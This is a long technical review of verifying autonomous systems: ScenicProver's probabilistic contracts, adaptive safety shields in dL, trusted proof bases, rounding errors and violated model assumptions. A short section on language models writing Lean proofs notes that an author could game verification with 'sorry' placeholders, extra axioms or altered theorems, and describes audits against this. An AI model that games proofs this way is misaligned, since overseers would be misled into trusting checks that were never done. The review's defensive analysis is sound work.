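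Composition yields the strongest contract that a system satisfies when each component meets its own contract, according to *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026). The system's probability bound comes from the union bound, which adds the components' failure probabilities. Twenty components at 99% each therefore guarantee only 80% for the system, and a hundred give no guarantee.

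ScenicProver computes many of the resulting contracts automatically with the software from *Pacti* (2023). When that fails, the user supplies a Lean proof.

The confidences multiply only if the procedures are independent. ScenicProver allows users to test several contracts on the same simulation runs, and those results are not independent. This makes little difference at high confidence. Two results at 99.9% hold together with confidence 99.8001% if they are independent and at least 99.8% if they are not. The difference is larger at low confidence, where two results at 60% give 36% with independence and at least 20% without it.

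A more important condition is that both bounds refer to the same distribution of traces. If a manufacturer measures the brakes on a dry test track, the 99% does not automatically apply to snowy scenarios. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise warns that engineers who combine probabilistic guarantees have to keep the assumptions behind each one.

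This condition also limits one advantage that Vin and colleagues describe, that developers need to check only the components they have changed. Changing one component can invalidate test results for another, though not proofs. For example, a new controller drives differently, so the camera records different situations, and the old perception test would describe a distribution of traces that the system no longer produces.

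Probabilistic contracts are older than ScenicProver. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, let some inputs behave randomly and others arbitrarily, and showed that such contracts still combine. Hampus and Nyberg study when one probabilistic contract refines another. In their example, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours must be below 0.05. Blohm, Fränzle and colleagues (2025) also study probabilistic contracts in *Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems*. Vin and colleagues say that recent papers in this area focus on abstract theory, whereas ScenicProver also produces the evidence.

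### Proving the easy scenarios and testing the hard ones

Vin and colleagues introduced the weak merge. Suppose one contract rests on a proof that covers the perception system in good conditions, and another on a test that covers it in all others. The merged contract assumes that one of the two conditions holds and guarantees one of the two results. This is generally a weak guarantee, since it doesn't specify which result holds. But if both contracts guarantee the same result, such as an error of at most 0.1 m, the merged contract guarantees it in all conditions.

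The formula in the table requires the exact share w, which the user may not know. ScenicProver avoids this by counting:

1. It draws a starting scene from the scenario program.
2. If the scene meets the assumption of the proved contract, it records a pass without simulating anything.
3. Otherwise it simulates the run and checks the tested contract.
4. At the end, it applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to all the scenes together.

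This saves time only if the applicable case can be identified from the starting scene. In the braking example, the weather and the width of the car in front are fixed from the start, so a quick check is enough. Checking an assumption that the car in front will never brake hard would usually require a full simulation.

Step 2 is valid only if the proof holds with certainty. The proofs for both case studies depend on assumed sensor specifications, so a recorded pass is only as reliable as those specifications.

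### The emergency braking results

When the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide and there is no rain or snow, both the radar and the laser are accurate by assumption. The median of three readings always lies between any two of them, or equals one of them, so it is accurate too, whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues state that these conditions cover 35% of the scenarios. They compared an analysis that uses this fact with one that tests perception in all conditions, for eight hours each:

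| | All conditions tested | Good conditions proved |
|---|---|---|
| Runs simulated | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Passes recorded from the proof | 0 | 1,876 |
| Runs with a distance error above 0.1 m | 220 | 197 |
| Bound for perception, at 99.9% confidence | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Bound for the whole car, at 99.8% confidence | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The counts exclude several hundred samples that ScenicProver rejected in each analysis. The last row follows from composition with the brakes: 92.55% + 99% − 100% = 91.55%, and likewise for the other column. The second analysis reached 93.27% after 15 minutes, more than the first reached in eight hours.

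**The two sets of results are hard to reconcile.** Both describe the same perception system in the same scenarios. If the radar and laser meet their specifications, errors occur only in bad conditions, and the proof should reduce the statistical margin without changing the estimated error rate. But the first analysis found errors in 6.1% of scenarios, and the second found them in 3.6% (197 of 5,519). At the lower rate, the first analysis should have found about 128 errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 220 it found.

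The first test's data indicate, at 99.9% confidence, that perception is accurate in at most about 95% of runs, which contradicts the 95.59% from the second. A possible explanation is that the simulated sensors sometimes violate their assumed specifications in good conditions. The first analysis would detect those errors, while the second would record the same scenarios as passes. The radar could be the source, because its simulated chance of failure rises as the car in front gets narrower and may not be zero at 1.8 m. Some other difference between the two test campaigns could also be responsible. Most of the three-point improvement comes from the lower error rate, so the improvement is weak evidence for the benefit of the method.

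Vin and colleagues also present the first analysis as testing the system as a single unit, but its assurance case shows a test of the perception contract, followed by the same composition and refinement as in the second analysis. A run therefore counts as a failure if the estimated distance is ever off by more than 0.1 m while the car is behind another, even if the car stops in time. A direct test of the system would have counted a run as a failure only if the car came within 5 m of the one in front. With no such failures in 3,594 runs, the bound would have been 99.81%.

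Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, object that contract methods cannot quantify the safety of a system whose contracts fail. ScenicProver bounds how often contracts fail, but has to treat every run in which one fails as unsafe. Watson and colleagues count a wrong network output only if it leads the system to an error state. They measure how often the network gives each output in each physical state, and use these frequencies to calculate how likely the whole system is to reach an error state.

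They also measure accuracy separately for each environmental condition. One network, which guides aircraft on taxiways, estimated the heading with 91.25% accuracy on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones. Their method requires a finite set of states, and its model draws a new error independently at every step. A real network that misreads one camera frame is likely to misread the next, so errors may last longer than the model predicts.

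The braking case contains no neural network. Its "camera" adds a small amount of normally distributed noise to the true distance from the simulator, and the radar and laser are similar stand-ins. ScenicProver can test a real network as a black box, but this example does not show how well that works. A network's errors would probably depend on the scene in ways that simple noise does not.

### The inspection drone results

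The second case is a simulated drone that has to stay more than 1 m from a wall and the floor. It gets its position from satellite navigation and from a system that tracks the drone's motion with a camera. A governor limits how fast the drone approaches either surface. The speed limit, in metres per second, is the estimated clearance in metres minus 3.2, capped at 2 towards the wall and 1.5 towards the floor.

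The contract also requires the drone to make progress when it has enough room. This rules out a drone that satisfies the clearance requirement by hovering in one place.

Vin and colleagues assume that, with good satellite reception and moderate wind, each position is accurate to within 0.3 m and the drone responds to commands within known limits. They prove the contract in Lean from these assumptions and from proofs about the governor. Reception was good and wind was moderate in 53% of the scenarios. In poor reception, satellite errors can reach 1.5 m, and the proof does not apply.

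| | Whole drone tested | Good conditions proved |
|---|---|---|
| Runs simulated in eight hours | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Passes recorded from the proof | 0 | 1,980 |
| Failures | 0 | 0 |
| Bound, at 99.9% confidence | 99.61% | 99.81% |

This comparison is more informative than the braking one because the first analysis tests the drone as a single unit. Neither analysis found a failure, so the improvement comes entirely from the larger number of passes. Each simulation took about 16.5 seconds, while the 1,980 scenes covered by the proof took almost no time.

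When no run fails, a proof that covers a share w of the scenarios multiplies the possible failure rate by about 1 − w. Covering 53% roughly halves it, from 0.39% to 0.19%. A tenfold reduction would require a proof for 90% of scenarios, including some of the hard ones. For the hard scenarios alone, the bound is still 99.60%. An operator who flies mostly in poor reception gains little from the proof, because the overall bound of 99.81% applies only to the mix of conditions in the scenario program.

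Both of the drone's bounds are far weaker than the 10⁻⁷ safety budget that Feng and colleagues give their shields, but that budget covers only false estimates caused by noise. The drone's bounds also cover other failures that simulated runs can reveal, such as a mistake in the control software. At the pace of the drone's simulations, reducing the drone's 0.19% bound to 10⁻⁷ would still take about 17 years with the proof, compared with 36 without it.

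The shield's theorem also covers runs of unlimited length, whereas "always" in a ScenicProver contract means until the simulation ends. Over 100 flights like the simulated ones, the drone's bound allows up to about a 19% chance of at least one failure.

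## What a machine has checked and what must be trusted

In both frameworks, theorem provers checked much of the reasoning about control and physics, people proved the statistical reasoning on paper, and unverified software does the calculations.

### The adaptive shield

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Every permitted action keeps the system safe while the bounds are true | Formal dL proof |
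| Each rule for computing a bound is correct for every possible value of the noise | Formal dL proof |
| A correct rule produces a false bound with at most the chosen probability | Paper proof |
| The whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε | Paper proof, published as a sketch |
| The monitor accepts exactly the actions that the envelope permits | Paper proof |
| The compiler, safety margins and budget accounts work as described | Python code without a proof |

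The first two rows cover 32 proof obligations. This total matches the published specifications if the two train tasks share one set of obligations, which gives 12 for invariants and 20 for rules for computing bounds. Feng and colleagues report that 27 of the 32 need no human help or only a trivial hint, such as one value to substitute. An experienced KeYmaera X user can prove each of the other five in under an hour. The hardest is proving that the train's invariant still holds after a control cycle on a track of unknown slope.

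A specification needs no human proof if its unknowns are numbers and its equations of motion have polynomial solutions, because an algorithm can then settle every proof obligation. The robot that crosses a river meets both conditions, but the train does not, because the slope of its track is an unknown function.

These times apply to a finished specification. An expert first has to write the model and find the invariant, and Feng and colleagues do not say how long that took.

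The boundary between the machine's work and the paper proofs runs through the middle of each estimate. Suppose the train's sensor took a reading ωᵢ at position xᵢ, with noise ηᵢ. The slope effect f changes by at most k per metre, so at the current position x

f(x) ≤ ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ| + ηᵢ

A theorem prover can check this inequality without probability theory because it holds for every value of ηᵢ. The shield cannot use the inequality directly because it does not have the value of ηᵢ.

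The paper proof replaces the unknown noise with a margin. The shield gives each reading a weight λᵢ, with weights that add up to 1, and computes

b = Σ λᵢ(ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ|) + z·σ·√(Σ λᵢ²)

Here σ is the spread of the noise, and z is the number of standard deviations that normally distributed noise exceeds with probability δ. The bound f(x) ≤ b is false only if the weighted average of the noise exceeds the margin. This happens with probability δ, so the bound is false with probability at most δ.

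This argument requires the agent to choose the weights before it sees the readings. No dL formula expresses this condition, which depends instead on the paper proof and on Python code that hides the readings from the agent.

This division lets experts write new shields without reasoning about statistics. Feng and colleagues proved the statistical theorem once, for every specification in their language, so a mistake in it could affect every shield.

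The paper's formal list of requirements states the rule about tightening bounds backwards, the kind of error that can go unnoticed without a machine checker. Taken literally, the reversed rule requires the robot's invariant to hold under a looser estimate of the bridge's position, but the invariant does not. A human reader can see what the rule was meant to say, but a theorem prover would have rejected the robot's specification.

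### ScenicProver

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| A component meets its contract | Lean proof, simulation test or assumption |
| Several contracts combine into a new one | Pacti, in most cases |
| One contract follows from another | Pacti, or a Lean proof if Pacti fails |
| The probabilities combine as claimed | Paper proofs |
| A component in Scenic matches its translation into Lean | Trusted software |
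| The test results give a valid lower bound | Paper proof and unverified code |

The version of the braking argument that proves the good conditions contains five Lean proofs. Two are about components (the throttle safety filter and the median filter), and three show that one contract follows from another. The corresponding drone argument contains six, three of each kind.

Pacti is an ordinary program, so a bug in it could introduce a contract that does not follow from the others. The translator poses a similar risk. Vin and colleagues defined the meaning of a small, loop-free part of Scenic in Lean, but the deployed component runs in Python. If the Lean definition and Python treat an operation differently, Lean checks a proof about a slightly different program from the one deployed.

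Vin and colleagues call the result a formally checked assurance case. This is accurate for the Lean proofs inside the case, but the final claim, such as 94.59% for the braking car, is not a Lean theorem. ScenicProver calculates it by applying the combination rules, which are proved on paper. Those proofs are short, and most use only the union bound and elementary logic, so a serious mistake in them is less likely than a bug in the software.

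### Small cores and large solvers

The trusted base of a proof is all the software and paper reasoning that must be correct for the proof to establish its stated conclusion. Interactive theorem provers add little to this base. In KeYmaera X, a core of about 1,700 lines of code checks every proof step. Thousands of lines of search procedures are outside the core, but a bug in them can only prevent a proof from succeeding.

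Proofs about physics usually reduce to questions of real arithmetic, such as whether one braking distance is always shorter than another. KeYmaera X sends these questions to an external solver, like Mathematica or Z3, and accepts the answer. The solver is much larger than the core, and a wrong answer could make a false theorem look proved.

Using a network verifier adds another large program that must be trusted. VerSAILLE relies on a network verifier to show that a neural network always stays inside an envelope. Vehicle likewise passes the result from the verifier Marabou to Agda, which does not repeat the analysis. Either proof could be wrong if the verifier missed an unsafe input.

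External solvers can be avoided, but the drawbacks are large. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) measured them in *LLM2Cert*, using dynamical systems for which a language model had proposed certificates. A certificate is a function whose properties imply that the system is stable or safe, much like an invariant. Their method sends most of the required properties to solvers, which search for counterexamples. If a solver reports that none exists, the method counts the property as proved. The method sends Lean the properties that the solvers leave unsettled, and some others directly.

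The method verified 81 certificates with 296 properties in total. Solvers settled 253 of the properties, and Lean proofs settled 43. At least 52 of the certificates had no properties proved in Lean, so they depend on the solvers' answers. When Cao and colleagues tried to prove everything in Lean, with a limit of 15 minutes per property, they succeeded for only 64 certificates. For systems described by polynomials, a successful Lean verification took 512 seconds on average, compared with 1.65 seconds for solvers.

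Some solvers also return a counterexample to a slightly loosened version of a property, which neither proves nor refutes the original. Many earlier tools accept such results, or leave out a small region where the calculation is difficult. Cao and colleagues rechecked 19 certificates that earlier tools had accepted, and only 11 passed under the exact conditions. Of the other eight, the results were inconclusive in this way for four, and four failed.

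### Real numbers in the proof, rounded numbers in the machine

The proofs use exact real numbers, but computers round. In the usual 64-bit floating-point format, 0.3 − 0.1 does not equal 0.2. A 32-bit floating-point number can store a position near 100 km only in steps of about 8 mm. A monitor that uses rounded numbers may therefore approve an action that the exact test would reject.

Rounding affects the safety budget too. If an agent starts with a budget of 10⁻⁷ and each bound uses half of what remains, the thirtieth bound uses 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The published formula for z begins with 1 − 2δ, where δ is the amount the bound uses. For the thirtieth bound, the nearest 64-bit number to 1 − 2δ corresponds to a δ of 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a program that follows the formula would produce a bound whose chance of being false is 19% higher than the amount deducted from the budget. Two bounds later, 1 − 2δ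 rounds to exactly 1 and the margin becomes infinite. The theorem does not cover the extra risk from rounding, although that risk is negligible here.

In ScenicProver, rounding can change what a contract means. The contract for the whole braking car assumes that, at every step, the new distance to the car in front exactly equals the old distance minus the relative speed. A run that breaks this equation by a tiny rounding error violates the assumption, so it counts as satisfying the contract whatever distance the car keeps. This problem disappears if the program defines the relative speed as that exact difference. Otherwise, the contract needs a small tolerance, which would make its proof harder.

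**VeriPhy**, by Bohrer and colleagues, extends safety proofs to machine code for fixed envelopes. It derives monitors from a dL proof and compiles them with a verified compiler. The compiled code represents each number by lower and upper limits that account for rounding. A comparison succeeds only if it is true for every value between those limits, so rounding can make the monitor stricter but not more permissive. Bohrer and colleagues also recheck KeYmaera X proofs in Isabelle/HOL, which reduces dependence on the KeYmaera X core.

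An adaptive shield needs more verified code than this. Its monitors are small. Feng and colleagues report that the monitor and fallback together contain between 84 and 180 basic elements, such as variables and operators. But VeriPhy would also have to cover the code that computes margins, deducts from the budget and ensures that the agent never reuses a reading.

**Neural networks** introduce rounding errors at every layer. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) accounts for these errors in the safety proof itself. It models control as a game in which the controller chooses an action and an opponent disturbs the sensor readings, the calculation and the action within fixed limits. A dL proof shows that the system stays safe whatever the opponent does. To keep the network's rounding errors within the limits, existing tools then choose a fixed-point format, which stores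 numbers with a set number of digits after the point. The resulting network code has a safety guarantee with no time limit. The paper applies the method to examples from cars and aircraft.

### Checking the probabilities by machine

A theorem prover could, in principle, check the probabilistic half as well. Both frameworks rely on standard mathematics, much of which is already in formal libraries.

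ScenicProver is the easier case, because its contracts and many of its proofs are already in Lean. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, includes probability theory and the union bound. Someone would still have to define the distribution of runs in Lean, prove the combination rules for it and formalise the Clopper-Pearson bound. Lean could then check the final percentage as a theorem whose premises are the test results and the outside assumptions.

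*Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) is the most closely related work on test results. Its system, MLCert, uses Coq (now Rocq) to prove bounds on how far a learned classifier's error on new data can exceed its error on the available examples. Estimating the pass rate for all runs from the number of simulations passed requires the same kind of inference. In Lean, Sonoda and colleagues (2025) proved a more general bound in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, and Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) formalised further tools in *Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4*.

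For shields, the individual probability calculations are also manageable. Mathlib already contains Chebyshev's and Hoeffding's inequalities, which Feng and colleagues use for noise that is not normally distributed. Two other parts are harder:

- The proof about physics and the proof about probability have to meet in one prover. Isabelle is a natural candidate, because it has a large probability library and Bohrer and colleagues have already used a formal version of dL there.
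- The agent decides what to measure and how much budget to spend as it goes along. A formal proof must show that none of these decisions reveals anything about the noise in an unused reading. The published sketch passes over this quickly.

CertRL (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2021) is a Coq proof that two classic reinforcement learning algorithms converge to an optimal policy. A shield's guarantee holds for any policy, optimal or not, so it does not depend on this result.

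Work on control theory is also moving to Lean. Cao and colleagues proved in Lean that a certificate with the required properties implies stability or safety, and Doll and Shames (2026) published *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*. These results do not include measurement noise, but anyone adding it would have less physics to formalise first.

### Proofs written by language models

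Writing formal proofs has required scarce specialists, but language models are changing this. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand. For the drone, which they describe as similarly complex, the coding assistant Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes.

This is one comparison between two different systems, and the researchers already had the braking proofs when they began the second. It also leaves out the time people spent choosing the contracts. Still, experience alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

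Cao and colleagues used a language model to propose certificates for 105 systems. The full method verified 81 of them in 2.5 hours, compared with 63 when the model made a single proposal and received no feedback.

In one of their examples, the system has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. It starts close to the origin and must stay out of a disc centred on (2, 2). The model produced a controller and the certificate 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The crucial condition to check is that the system moves inward at every point on this circle. Three solvers could not check it because it involved a cosine over an unlimited range, and a fourth ran out of time.

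The language model then tried to prove the property in Lean. Its first attempt used a lemma name that did not exist, and its second passed an argument of the wrong form. The third attempt worked. It split the certificate's rate of increase on the circle into three parts. The controller contributes at least 1, an interaction between the coordinates contributes at least −0.7, and the cosine term contributes at least 0. The total rate is therefore at least 0.3, so the system moves inward.

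Error messages make a large difference to this process. Cao and colleagues took 26 properties for which the first Lean proof had failed and tested three kinds of feedback:

| Feedback after a failed proof | Properties eventually proved |
|---|---|
| Only that the proof failed | 1 |
| Lean's full error output | 17 |
| The type of error, its location, the remaining goal and matching lemmas | 21 |

Automatic proof writing would help less with shields, since only five of their 32 obligations took real effort. Help with finding invariants would probably save more time. Cao and colleagues' method does something similar, but it certifies one particular controller, while an envelope has to be safe for every action it permits.

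### Correct proofs of wrong statements

The prover checks every step, so a checked proof does not require trust in its author. An unreliable author can waste time, but the prover rejects any invalid step.

An author could still cheat by changing the theorem, adding a convenient axiom or leaving a gap. Lean allows a placeholder called `sorry` in unfinished proofs and only warns about it. Cao and colleagues therefore let the language model write only the body of a proof, and an automatic audit rejects placeholders and any axiom beyond Lean's standard ones. ScenicProver also keeps the proof's author from choosing the theorem statement, by generating it from the contract, but Vin and colleagues do not describe an audit for placeholders or extra axioms.

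None of this helps if the contract itself is wrong. An example is the faulty formula for the braking system's median filter:

min(max(d₁, d₂), max(d₁, d₂), max(d₂, d₃))

Unless this is a misprint, Lean has verified a filter that does not compute the median. Later proofs would not necessarily reveal the mistake. If d₁ comes from the radar, d₂ from the laser and d₃ from the camera, the result is never below the laser reading and never above the higher of the radar and laser readings. It is therefore accurate whenever the radar and laser are both accurate, so the proof for good conditions still succeeds.

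The contract for the brakes is too exact. It requires full braking to lower the speed by exactly 0.9 metres per step in each time step, or to zero. No physical brake is that exact, so a real car would almost always fail a literal test of the contract. Lean takes the contract as a premise and can check only what follows from it. An engineer has to notice that the contract should instead require a speed reduction within some range, and then prove that the car still stops in time.

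## What happens when an assumption about the world is false

A machine-checked proof of the right statement still depends on premises about the train, its sensors and its track, which a theorem prover cannot check. If the noise is somewhat larger than assumed, an engineer can calculate how much the bound ε grows. If the brakes are weaker than the model allows, ε no longer bounds the risk, but the shield keeps running and deducting from its safety budget as usual.

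### Noise with a larger spread

In the train specification of Feng and colleagues, the sensor noise is normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ. A bound that is allowed to fail once in ten million times therefore includes a margin of 5.2σ. If the true standard deviation is 1.5σ, that margin covers only 3.5 true standard deviations, and the bound fails about 2.6 times in ten thousand.

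The smaller the intended probability, the more it suffers from such a mistake:

| Intended failure probability | True spread 10% larger | True spread 50% larger | True spread twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 in 1,000 | 20 in 1,000 | 61 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.3 in 100,000 | 220 in 100,000 | 1,600 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 11 in 10 million | 2,600 in 10 million | 47,000 in 10 million |

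The chance that normal noise exceeds z standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2). Dividing z by 1.5 divides the exponent by 2.25, so for z = 5.2 the exponent changes from −13.5 to −6.

The total failure probability can also exceed its budget. An agent that splits a budget of 10⁻⁷ into ten equal parts uses a wider margin for each bound, but with the larger noise, the probability that at least one of the ten bounds fails is up to 9 in 10,000. With a hundred parts, it is up to 3 in 1,000.

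The spread is fairly easy to check. An engineer can park the train where a survey has established the slope and record the sensor's errors. About 10,000 independent readings are enough to estimate σ to within roughly 1%. The designer can also assume a larger σ. Raising it by half widens every margin by half, which matters little with a precise sensor. It matters more on the regular track with its noisy sensor, where the margin for 100 averaged readings would rise from 0.52 to 0.78 m/s² and the slope effect is at most 2.5 m/s².

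### Noise with a different shape

The shape of the distribution is much harder to check, because a 5.2σ margin depends on errors so rare that almost no test contains one.

Suppose one reading in 10,000 comes from an electrical glitch and has ten times the usual spread. The overall standard deviation rises by only 0.5%, and a test with 1,000 readings has a 90% chance of containing no glitch. Yet a bound based on one reading fails about 3 times in 100,000, which is 300 times as often as intended.

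Averaging 25 readings barely helps, because a single glitch can move the average past the margin, and the bound still fails about 2.4 times in 100,000. Averages of many independent readings approach a normal distribution, but they do so last in the far tail, which determines how often the bound fails.

To check the tail directly, an engineer would need about 30 million independent readings with no error above 5.2σ. That would show, with 95% confidence, that such errors occur less than once in ten million readings. At one reading per second, the test would take 347 days, and it would cover only the weather, vibration and sensor ages present during that time.

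A proof can instead use an inequality that does not depend on the distribution's shape. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, however, Chebyshev's inequality requires a margin of about 3,160 standard deviations, compared with 5.2 for a Gaussian. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much narrower margin, but it assumes that values stay within fixed limits, and those limits have to include the glitches.

### Errors that readings share

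If every pair of readings has correlation ρ, the average of n readings has a standard deviation of

(σ/√n) × √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 25 readings and a correlation of 0.1, the second factor is 1.84. The shield's margin then covers 2.8 standard deviations instead of 5.2, and the bound fails about 0.24% of the time. Adding readings makes the bound fail more often, because the shield narrows its margin faster than the error shrinks. With 100 readings, the bound fails almost 6% of the time.

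A correlation like this arises when the readings share a small error. For instance, temperature might shift the sensor's zero point by a different amount each day. An engineer cannot see the shift in one day's data, because it stays constant all day and looks like part of the slope. The engineer can detect it only by comparing readings from many days at a place where the slope is known.

Even a small shared error can make failure much more likely. Suppose a sensor with a spread of 1 m/s² always reads 0.1 m/s² too low. This hardly matters for a single reading, but averaging 100 readings reduces the spread to 0.1 m/s². The error is then a full standard deviation, and the failure probability rises from 10⁻⁷ to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

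An expert can allow for this in two ways. One is to widen the margin by the second factor in the formula, which requires a bound on ρ. The other is to add the shared error to the specification as an unknown with fixed bounds, so that the dL proof covers its worst value. Both require measurements from many days.

### A sensor that feeds both the controller and the estimator

Feng and colleagues hide the readings from the agent so that it can't select favourable ones. This is easy in a simulation, where the agent gets its exact position and speed from the simulator. A real train's controller might need the same accelerometer readings as the estimator.

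This can cause trouble even if no part of the system searches for favourable noise. Suppose the controller speeds up whenever a reading suggests a gentle slope. The inference policy takes only the speed as input, and it has learned to request a new bound after the train speeds up. Readings that happen to be too low then trigger most of the requests.

In an extreme case, the controller receives 100 readings on a stretch of even slope, and only the lowest leads to a request. Each reading would produce a false bound with probability 10⁻⁷, so the lowest does so with probability about 10⁻⁵. But the shield computes only one bound, so it deducts only 10⁻⁷.

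Averages are even more vulnerable. An agent that could average the lowest 25 of 100 readings would get a result about 1.27σ below the true slope effect. The margin for 25 readings is only 1.04σ, so the bound would be false more than nine times in ten.

The safety theorem excludes these cases by requiring that, in every state of the environment, the noise in a requested reading follows the stated distribution. Once the controller has reacted to a reading, the train's state carries information about that reading's noise, and the requirement fails. Engineers can look for the problem by tracing where each sensor's data goes. They can also check in recorded journeys whether the readings used for requested bounds have larger errors than other readings.

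Giving the shield a separate sensor solves the problem if the two sensors do not share errors. If the noise in successive readings is independent, the controller could instead use the odd-numbered readings and the estimator the even-numbered ones. The shield could also compute a bound from every reading, whether or not the agent requests one, and deduct from the budget for each. For 100 readings and a budget of 10⁻⁷, this raises the margin only from 5.2σ to 6σ.

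### Constants and laws of motion

The limit k on how quickly the slope can change is a different kind of assumption because it is not probabilistic. If the track's slope changes faster than k, a slope bound can be false on every journey, and no part of the safety budget covers that error.

Measurements can't prove that a value of k is correct, because the track could be steeper between any two measured points, but they can refute it. On the irregular track, where k = 0.002, two readings taken 30 m apart should differ by at most 0.06 m/s² plus about 0.007 for noise. A larger difference would be strong evidence that k is too small.

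A false k does not always lead to an accident. Suppose a train is moving at 30 m/s, can brake at 4 m/s² and has a slope reading of 0.034 m/s², taken 30 m back. The shield reserves 136 m for stopping. If the slope effect really grows by 0.004 m/s² per metre, twice the assumed limit, the train still stops within 125 m because the formula is conservative in other ways. If it grows by 0.008 m/s² per metre, the train needs 143 m, so it overshoots by 6 m if it brakes at the last permitted moment.

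There is no such cushion when a quantity that the model treats as fixed changes during the run, as when brakes fade as they heat up. The shield keeps the tightest bound it has found, so a limit measured on cold brakes stays in force after they get hot. Suppose the shield has established that the brakes deliver at least 95% of the commanded 2 m/s² and that the slope reduces this by at most 0.05 m/s². It then allows 108 m for a stop from 20 m/s. If the brakes fade to 85%, the train may need 121 m.

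An expert could instead model the brakes' effectiveness as an unknown function of time with a limit on how fast it changes. Bounds on the effectiveness would then loosen as they age, just as slope bounds loosen with distance. The proof would no longer assume that the brakes never fade, only that they fade no faster than the limit.

Other people and vehicles are part of the physical model too. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* that the model must include every action other agents might take in each state. The model can leave open which action they choose, but if an agent takes an action the model omits, the proof does not cover what follows.

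### Monitors that check the model while it runs

ModelPlex, the method that derives the shield's controller monitor, can also derive a model monitor. This is a formula that compares the states at the start and end of a whole control cycle. For the basic train, it checks whether some time t of at most T seconds satisfies

v⁺ = v + at and x⁺ = x + vt + at²/2

As long as this formula holds in every cycle, the real journey matches a run of the model, so the proof applies to the journey so far.

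A false assumption may be detected too late to prevent an accident. Suppose a train's braking rate is 2 m/s² in the model but 1.9 m/s² in reality. The train starts braking from 20 m/s with 100 m left, which is exactly the stopping distance the model predicts. After one second its speed is 18.1 m/s instead of 18, a difference a good speedometer can detect. But the train now has 81 m left and needs 86 m to stop. The fallback action can't prevent the overrun because it is full braking, which the train is already doing.

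A monitor is more useful if it finds the weakness during an earlier, gentler stop, because the operator can then correct the constant before an emergency. In an emergency, the monitor can still trigger measures that the model leaves out, such as a second braking system or a warning to passengers. Mitsch and Platzer's method guarantees a safe fallback after a violation only if the deviation from the model has a known limit and the designer has allowed for it in advance.

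An adaptive shield makes monitoring harder because its model permits many values of the unknowns, and the monitor must check whether any of them could explain the observed motion. Sensor noise adds false alarms. If the tolerance is wide enough to prevent them, the monitor misses small deviations, such as a brake that is 5% too weak.

Fulton and colleagues discuss what a learning system should do after a mismatch between its model and reality. One earlier method steers the system back towards states where the model's predictions are accurate. They report that this seems to work when the errors are small and intermittent, but they do not consider it principled.

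A learned policy that is safe on its own would also help, since a shield with a wrong model might fail to intervene. Researchers have suggested training the policy to be safe by penalising it whenever the shield rejects an action it proposes. In experiments by Fulton and colleagues, this penalty lowered performance and did not steer the policy away from unsafe states.

They prefer a system that works out why its prediction was wrong, builds a corrected model and then derives new control rules with a new proof. In an exploratory experiment, they gave a program its list of actions and let it learn what each action did. The program learned much better constraints than its designers had supplied. The experiment used a video game, where a mistake during learning does no harm.

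### Positions estimated from images

The shield's theorem allows for noise in measurements of the unknowns but assumes the machine's own state is known exactly. The test for accelerating uses the train's measured position and speed directly. At 20 m/s, a speedometer that reads 0.5 m/s too low makes a stopping distance of 105 m look like 100 m, and ε does not include this error.

Fixed error limits can solve the problem for a speedometer. The designer assumes the highest speed and the farthest-forward position consistent with the reading. But a camera's error has no useful limit, because a vision system can miss an object completely or detect one that isn't there. Fulton and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has to stop at a stop sign. The proof treats the sign's position as a known number, but a real car has to find the sign in an image.

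The program FOSSIL combines a shield with image input. It compares parts of the image with stored pictures of the objects that matter for safety, and passes the objects' positions to a safety monitor. The learned policy still receives the whole image. In the Atari game *Road Runner*, the monitor needs only the positions of the bird, a car and a coyote, but the policy can also learn to collect bird seed, which earns points but is not part of the safety model.

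Fulton and colleagues acknowledge that FOSSIL does not show that the matching is reliable. They suggest checking properties that any sensible vision system should have, for example, that objects don't vanish from one moment to the next or change identity with the lighting. The available tools do not fit this task well, because provers for physical systems handle changes over time but usually work with only 10 to 15 equations, while network verifiers accept images but ignore time.

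Treating vision errors as random also means that their risk adds up for as long as the car drives. A shield can stop computing slope bounds once its budget is gone, which stops the risk from those bounds growing, but it has to keep estimating where the obstacles are. If the vision system misplaces an obstacle with probability 10⁻⁶ per decision, and the car makes one decision per second, the union bound reaches 100% after less than 12 days of driving. This method therefore can't give a guarantee for runs of unlimited length.

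If an object does not move, the designer can avoid the repeated risk by treating its position as an unknown constant. The robot that crosses a river, for example, computes bounds on the bridge's position once and keeps them. But the proof then needs a noise model for the camera, and a normal distribution does not describe the errors of a network that mistakes an advertisement for a stop sign.

With a perception contract, the proof uses a set of possible outputs instead of the exact position, and a test can estimate how often the real vision system stays within that set. But the test would again need about 30 million independent images to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁷, and consecutive video frames are far from independent.

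### The scenario program and the simulator

ScenicProver can test a vision system without a formula for its errors, because it only counts how often a contract holds. The result depends instead on the scenario program and the simulator. Vin and colleagues state that their tests are sound for the simulated system, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

The scenario program may produce conditions at the wrong frequencies. Suppose it produces snow in 5% of runs, but 10% of real drives have snow. If nothing else is known about the extra snowy drives, they could all fail, so the bound would drop by five percentage points, from 94.59% to 89.59% for the emergency braking system.

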